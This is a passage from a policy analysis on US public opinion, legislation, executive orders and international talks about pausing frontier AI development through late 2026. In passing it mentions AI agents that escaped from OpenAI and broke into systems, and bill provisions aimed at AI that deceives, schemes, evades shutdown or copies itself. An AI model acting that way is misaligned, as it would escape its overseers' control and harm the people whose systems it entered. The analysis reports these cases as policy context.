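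The AI Policy Institute's sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and its results by age are a reason to be careful with it because they differ from those of other polls. In the institute's poll, 73% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The questions differed, so both patterns could be real. An unusual sample might shift the institute's figures by several points, but it would have to be very unusual to reverse a 45-point lead.

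### China and the price of a pause

Most voters choose caution over speed on AI even when a poll mentions competition with China, which politicians who oppose a pause often warn would overtake the United States. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

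Voters who chose caution in these polls may still expect the United States to stay in the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% put more priority on keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and only 17% on giving developers freedom to innovate. Respondents could support both caution and strategic advantage without contradiction because they did not have to say what they would want if caution let China pull ahead.

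The closest question to a treaty was about shared international safety standards. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents the case for them, then the case against, including the claim that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Respondents supported the standards by 55% to 26% overall, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. The lead was clear but much smaller than the one for domestic standards. The warning about China may explain some of the gap, as may dislike of foreign influence over American companies, which the question also mentioned.

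Pollsters rarely mention a serious drawback of slowing or pausing AI. According to the campaign group Demand Progress, Gallup found that 80% of Americans want the government to put AI safety first even if this slows development. But slower development is not much of a sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. A harder question would mention delayed medical treatments or a fall in the value of people's pensions. Bryson Gillette found that 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so a pause that postponed cures would probably be less popular, though it is not known by how much.

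Sponsors affect poll results mainly through choices like these. Campaign groups and news organisations both find that most Americans want caution, so sponsor bias cannot explain that finding. Much of the evidence that the public supports an actual halt comes from organisations that want one or from pollsters who gave no argument against it. When CBS News offered both slowing down and stopping as options, people preferred slowing down.

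### An experiment that nobody seems to have done

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of wording, because the polls may also differ in their sample, date and preceding questions. Pollsters can isolate it with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign half of their respondents to each version of a question. No published experiment appears to have done this for a conditional and an unconditional pause.

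The AI Policy Institute's forced choices are useful but not a substitute. Its published questions do not indicate a split sample, so the same people probably answered all three. Someone who had just chosen guardrails over no regulation may have chosen them again to be consistent.

A proper test of whether support differs between conditional and unconditional pauses would be inexpensive. A survey could ask half its respondents about a treaty that halts development if government testers find a dangerous capability, and the other half about one that halts it immediately until developers show that they can continue safely. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference in support of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

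Many respondents might miss the difference between the two versions, so the pollster should also ask about the case where the designs differ: if experts have tested a model and cannot agree whether it is dangerous, should the company keep training it or stop? Most people would probably choose to stop, at least for AI smarter than humans, since 82% want companies to demonstrate control. Existing polls don't provide enough evidence to infer the answer for more ordinary models.

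### How much voters care

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Chow writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger about AI data centres helped them, and that well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Opponents of development also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. The successful measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

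These results show that opposition can produce binding rules, but the rules restrict buildings, not AI models. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A voter who opposes a local data centre because of noise or water bills may not object to its owner training a bigger model in another state.

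There is some evidence that AI itself matters more than those reasons suggest. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would rather ban a local data centre than allow one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would still prefer a ban if the centre's AI systems had to follow safety, transparency and other rules. The rules also included job protections such as retraining, so the difference might reflect fear of unemployment more than fear of losing control of AI.

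#### One percent

When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In CBS News exit polls, data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

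These findings are probably both right, though they seem contradictory, because a voter can treat five issues as major factors and still have only one main reason for choosing a candidate. Data centres also affect electricity bills and local land, so people may not have counted them as AI. Cygnal's figure should worry supporters of a pause more, because a pause would require politicians to override powerful companies and perhaps accept slower economic growth. A politician who voted against a pause would apparently lose few votes over that alone.

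In the Talking Points Memo survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests some electoral effect, but it is a correlation from before the election and does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said that voters were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. According to Mills, Mamo attributed their anger to a feeling that life was speeding up and slipping out of their control.

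Public support for restricting AI can matter even when voters give the issue low priority. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A government that already wanted to restrict AI would therefore face little public resistance at first. In a discussion for The Argument, an online magazine, the political data analyst Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Yank-Jacobs worried that this would take a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in evidently wasn't enough for most voters, since AI still came last in November.

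In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, and 15% expected it to become less important.

### Who would run it?

A pause also needs someone to start, enforce and end it, and Americans do not have much confidence in either political party or the federal government on AI. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% the Republicans, and 49% neither party, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The sample of 2,545 adults came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. Two thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Two thirds also disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

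People can want more regulation without expecting it to work. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found in May that two thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use. Such pessimism could weaken support for either kind of pause once a government had to run it. Someone who distrusts officials may doubt the tests they run under a conditional treaty, or may suspect that they will prolong an unconditional pause for political reasons.

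When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Although the industry was the most common single choice, 61% chose some part of government. Similarly, 62% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led standards to company-led ones.

People were more comfortable with scientists. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how anyone should develop superhuman AI. National regulators and independent scientific organisations were close behind. This is consistent with a treaty in which expert bodies assess models, or one that ends when scientists agree that development can safely continue. However, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and they would be hard to reassure under any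 treaty design.

### Outside the United States

These polls all come from the United States, and a treaty would also depend on other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences in several countries, begins by having people rate on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether it requires regulation. It also asks whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if that means giving up some national sovereignty. Any treaty would require giving up some sovereignty, but this question is about global problems in general. Someone who gave the highest rating to all three items could support either kind of pause, or neither.

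The American results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. For Americans, an outright halt would restrict companies that employ Americans and dominate the world market. For people in Britain or the EU, it would mostly restrict foreign companies, so voters might find it easier to support, or might see it as locking in their dependence on American models. China's leading developers are several months behind, so people there would not yet be giving up a lead by supporting a halt.

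There is too little evidence to say whether people in Britain, the EU or China would prefer the conditional treaty or the immediate halt. This gap matters most for China, because both designs require its government to join. Chinese polls would also be harder to interpret, since respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

### What most Americans would probably accept

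The evidence suggests that the public prefers letting AI development continue under compulsory safety rules to halting everything above today's level. The main evidence is a survey question that made respondents choose between guardrails and a ban, and the CBS News result supports the same conclusion. A better sample is unlikely to show the opposite preference, though a serious accident might reverse it.

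For AI smarter than humans, however, most Americans seem to want companies to show that they can control such systems before building them. A conditional treaty that let training continue whenever the tests were inconclusive would not satisfy them, at least near that level. OpenAI's November proposal comes closer, because it would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold.

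How firmly the public supports a pause is much less certain. No pollster has described a treaty with a specific trigger, a years-long halt and inspections to enforce it, and then asked people whether they would still support the treaty if it made them poorer.

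## What the US government and Congress support

President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and his administration has mostly relied on voluntary measures, although most Americans want compulsory safety rules. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he said the United States would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He also attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

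Trump may not have meant superintelligence in the researchers' sense. He announced in the same speech that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So he may have promised only to encourage AI in general, which would still rule out a pause. His administration had rejected global governance of AI in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

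### A review that no model can fail

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. The review works like this:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
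2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Developers' participation is voluntary at every step. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

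The order sets no consequence for a bad result. The test determines only whether a model is covered, and the government wants to see covered models early and put them to use. Agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain these models for their own defense. Under a conditional treaty, the same test result might halt the model's development. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be covered.

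The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but sees it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. A future government could build a conditional pause on the order, since it would already have a test and an agency to set the threshold. The current administration doesn't seem to want that. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models.

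An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). The British institute, AISI, needs six to eight weeks for its full sequence of tests, so 90 days would have been enough. Thirty days is enough only for automated tests and some manual work.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Outsiders could not check whether a developer had privately agreed to delay a model after a worrying result.

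### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four things that the companies should do:

- monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including any attempts to hack other systems
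- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check it as well
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive the reports

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

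Only the board committee could plausibly stop a model under the accord. It must ensure that the company fixes any problems, and it could hold back a release until then. The outside auditor can only report what it finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Two companies could therefore give their auditors quite different tasks.

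*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is weaker in one respect than what companies promised in Seoul two years earlier, because none of its four layers includes a threshold or a halt. It improves on Seoul by adding outside auditors, and its signatories accept that its measures could later become law.

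### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The administration forced a model off the market once, in June 2026. Its export controls on foreign users led Anthropic to disable both Mythos and the scaled-back Claude Fable 5, as Andrea Miotti recounted in Persuasion.

US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic presumably could not tell reliably which of its users were American, so it had to cut off everyone to comply with a rule that covered only foreign nationals. The executive order from earlier that month did not prevent this, because it rules out compulsory licensing only under its own section on frontier models and leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged.

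The withdrawal was a government halt, probably prompted by the models' cyber capabilities. But the government did not restrict training and restricted only foreigners, which suggests that it wanted to keep them from using a powerful tool. Such a restriction would do little against a model that might escape human control, because that model would be dangerous whoever used it.

Unlike a conditional pause, the export controls did not require the government to announce a threshold beforehand, or require anyone to show that the models were safe before the government lifted the restriction. This makes export controls fast and flexible, but companies cannot plan around them and other countries cannot rely on them. A president could use them against a harmless model, or not use them against a dangerous one.

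### The Sanders and Casar bill, clause by clause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the main proposal in Congress for an outright pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

The temporary pause would stop development of advanced AI immediately. Development could resume once a new federal body was running and had established rules and a way to review models, even if no one had shown that AI had become safer.

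A department that had to hire experts and write rules from scratch would probably need a year or more. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly took over existing agencies. The timing would also depend heavily on the president, who could try to end the pause quickly with weak rules or could prolong it by leaving the department half-staffed.

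After the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The developer would bear the burden of proof, as in the stricter versions of a conditional treaty.

The sponsors of the permanent ban narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. At first it included systems that only match human abilities. The later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This explains why news reports of the definition disagree. If courts applied the later wording, a system that was only as good as people at office work would no longer count as superintelligence.

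The bill might still cover such a system, because it also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. These characteristics work like the triggers in a conditional pause. But today's models can already deceive people, so this clause could prohibit models already on sale unless regulators interpreted deception narrowly.

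The proposal would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientific advisers, to monitor frontier models throughout their development and use. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A day before the sponsors first announced the proposal, all G20 members had endorsed principles advising against new regulators just for AI, at a meeting that two senior US officials co-hosted, according to Forkast.

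**Penalties and foreign policy.** The bill includes prison sentences for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that a company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use tools such as export controls to prevent its development abroad. The domestic pause would not wait for those agreements.

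#### Who supports it, and what happens next

Some employees of AI companies have endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, and it polls well, but it has little visible support in Washington. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it.

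The sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in the November midterms. They would have to reintroduce it, however, because any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Opponents in the Senate could then demand 60 votes to end debate, and if Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers.

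Sanders had tried a less direct approach in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Companies could keep training models on the chips they already had, so progress would slow but not stop. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders quoted AI executives who had said they would support slowing down if others did too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres has also made allies of Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

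### Compulsory testing has sponsors in both parties

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would make tests of advanced AI compulsory. The Department of Energy would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

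The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary would need Congress's approval to change this definition of an advanced system, so the threshold could easily become outdated as training gets more efficient. The bill's list of harmful incidents includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", according to Congress Docket. A conditional treaty would test for much the same dangers.

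Hawley's bill is the closest of these proposals to a conditional pause, but Legisletter's summary does not mention any duty to stop if a model does badly in testing. A company would have to let the government test its model but might then be free to continue. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could afford if they badly wanted to avoid the tests. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

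Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, proposed a similar programme. In a December 2025 summary from her office, the Department of Energy would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. A later draft from her office would require developers to participate and penalise those that do not.

The offices of Rep. Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Trahan, a Democrat, have both published a summary of the draft Great American AI Act. The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, a firm basis in law. The draft defines safety frameworks for frontier developers and "independent verification organizations", which suggests that outside bodies would check the companies' work.

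| Proposal | Sponsors or authors | Main restriction on developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | An immediate pause, then federal approval |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Compulsory testing above 10^26 operations |
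| Blackburn's draft | Blackburn (Republican) | Compulsory participation in a similar programme |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety frameworks, probably with outside verification |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | None; voluntary guidelines for AI agents |

The table shows that Republicans have backed proposals for testing, standards and guidelines, but neither of the proposals that would stop something immediately. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as voluntary, requires the least of companies.

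Congress has also let earlier proposals lapse. One bill in the previous Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and cloud computing. The office could have kept many of the records that a treaty for either kind of pause would need.

### What states can do

New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials stop a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

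States may soon have less power to regulate AI. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, apparently the Great American AI Act, that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrode state laws before agreeing on mandatory federal tests, developers would face fewer binding rules than they do now.

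### The main obstacles

#### Losing to China

Trump describes AI as a race and told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot". A large lead would weaken his case against a short pause, because the country could stop for a while and still be ahead. Outside estimates put the lead at six or seven months, which would allow a pause of a few months but not several years.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be useful for a conditional treaty but would fall well short of a halt. Trump discussed AI with President Xi in September, but their talks did not produce a pause.

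#### Lobbying and investment

The June order was scaled back before Trump signed it, even though it was voluntary. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said that day that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he signed twelve days later reduced the government's access from 90 days to 30.

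The timing suggests that lobbying worked, though Trump may have agreed with the callers anyway. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days and did not get them. The industry is also divided. The Los Angeles Times notes that Trump's resistance to oversight has put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. Those executives want common rules, which is different from wanting to stop, and their companies are still investing heavily in larger models. A bill that halted training would threaten those investments far more than one that required tests.

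#### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty for either kind of pause would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so supporters would need votes from both parties. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that inspectors could detect secret tests. Senators could raise the same objection about hidden chips, with more reason, because the tools for monitoring chips are less developed.

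A conditional treaty would probably be easier to ratify than an unconditional one. A senator could vote for it hoping that no American model would ever trigger a pause, while an outright halt would immediately stop work at some of the country's most valuable companies. Inspections would be a problem for either treaty.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Barack Obama did this with the Iran nuclear deal, which made it easy for Donald Trump to leave. Congress can also approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both chambers, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. An AI agreement approved this way would be harder to abandon than one made by a president alone, but it would still need the president's support.

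### Which design has more backing?

A conditional pause has more stated support than an unconditional one, because compulsory testing has sponsors in both parties and no Republican has sponsored an outright pause. The difference is smaller than it looks, since testing is only the first half of a conditional pause, and a senator who supports tests has not necessarily agreed to stop a model that fails them.

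Congress has given neither approach much priority. In early September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. By then, Hawley's bill had been before the Senate for nearly a year. Sanders and Casar have asked Democrats to prioritize their bill, but few people voted mainly on AI in the election, so the party has little reason to do so.

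The government has used export controls to restrict who may use a model, but no federal law or order requires a company to stop training one, either now or after a failed test. The new Congress could most easily change this by adding a testing requirement to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. An outright pause would be much harder to pass this way, because Republicans who supported the rest of the bill would have a strong reason to remove it.

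## What China, the United Nations and other governments have accepted

Either kind of treaty would need China as well as the United States. So far China has accepted talks, a channel for warnings and a general principle of human control, none of which limits development. Most of the governments that ask for more do not have companies that train the most advanced models.

### What the US and China have agreed

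In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither country was known to want AI to make that decision, and the presidents set up no way to check compliance. According to *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, a May 2026 report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, little further cooperation had followed.

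Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing that month. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. He wanted the two countries to promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks in September, during trade negotiations. This puts senior officials with access to both presidents in charge of the dialogue, but it also means a trade dispute could easily interrupt it. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that brings governments and AI companies together, writes that these officials concentrate on financial stability and misuse. He wants them to also discuss loss of control and self-improving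 AI.

#### Two accounts of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments separately announced the results of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026". Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and include a communication channel for incidents.

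The White House's name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI and doesn't change the talks. But it could cause trouble in a treaty, because if American officials call all AI "super intelligence", a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot as they use the term.

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says they might need the channel because, if AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no clear way to convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate.

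A warning channel could help prevent a war started by mistake. It could also carry the incident reports that would trigger a pause under a conditional treaty, once the parties had agreed on what each must stop.

#### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the formal dialogue between officials had not yet taken place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the date of that dialogue as 27 November. No published report appears to confirm that the officials met.

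The day after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention military limits.

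The Czech report also raises the question of how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation once or have to confirm every strike. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The two governments are evidently willing to discuss the dangers of AI while competing as hard as before.

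### What China has said about limits

None of China's announcements about the dialogue mentions a threshold, a red line or a slowdown. China also did not join the 27 countries that agreed in Seoul to develop common risk thresholds. (They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit passed without any common thresholds.)

Chinese officials talk about AI safety. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He was presenting safety measures as a way to develop AI faster, so his remark is weak evidence that China wants a pause.

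Chinese scientists have supported much stricter limits on AI than their government has. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several of the country's leading computer scientists joined Bengio, Hinton and others in proposing red lines for AI. The red lines included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These scientists may influence officials, but they cannot commit China to anything.

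China has binding rules at home. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm first. Officials can enforce this condition on release, and the United States has no equivalent. But the assessments deal mostly with political content, discrimination and privacy, and they do not stop a company from training a model that it does not offer to the public.

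For a conditional treaty, China would also need someone to decide when a model had become too dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed forces with a stake in AI, plus newer technical networks, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. In the United States, several agencies want to lead the voluntary review. The report predicts that the dialogue will take at least one or two years to produce a set of smaller arrangements, rather than a single arms control treaty.

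The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the US and Chinese governments could define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and stolen models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says even that is too much to expect in the next phase, and recommends regular meetings between technical experts. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would be a useful start for a conditional treaty, since a rule that developers must prove something before release could later be extended to training.

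### What governments asked for at the United Nations

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and two former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to set up strong enforcement. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without permission.

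A red line can work like either kind of pause. A rule against building any system able to copy itself would act as a trigger, because developers could continue until a test found that ability. A rule against giving AI control of nuclear weapons would restrict use and could leave training unrestricted. Governments would have to decide whether each line applied to a capability, a use or an incident. By late November 2026, weeks before the signatories' deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

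#### The September call

The closest governments have come is a statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the full text and 22 signatures. Two of them are Finnish and one belongs to the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries and the EU's executive. The signatories ask for three things:

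- Companies should develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request calls for a meeting when a threshold is crossed. The states that meet might then order a halt, but the signatories have not promised to support one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and gives no technical thresholds, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not explicitly propose a slowdown. Governments would also need to do more than the first request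 asks, since companies can change their own protocols.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories.

#### The rest of the week

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned on the day of the call that safeguards were "unravelling". The panel can inform governments, but its mandate does not allow it to tell them what to do. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the assembled leaders.

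| Who spoke that week | What they asked for | Thresholds | Slowdown or prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, Norway and 18 other countries, with the European Commission president | Testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | Yes, as a reason for states to meet | Neither |
| France | Stronger controls | None reported | None reported |
| United States | No international scheme to govern AI | No | Trump opposed both |
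| China, in its agreement with the US | Dialogue and an incident channel | No | Neither |
| Guterres, for the UN | "Responsible pacing" and support for the September call | Yes, through the call | Something close to a slowdown |

Guterres took the strongest position on the pace of AI development, but a UN secretary-general cannot commit member states. No government in the table is reported to have asked for a ban on superintelligence.

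On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The briefing created no obligations, but the council can adopt resolutions that all UN members must obey, so in theory it could impose either kind of pause faster than states could negotiate a treaty. However, the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto a resolution.

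### Europe's power to take a model off the market

The EU has gone further in law than any of these governments went in New York. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, roughly like this:

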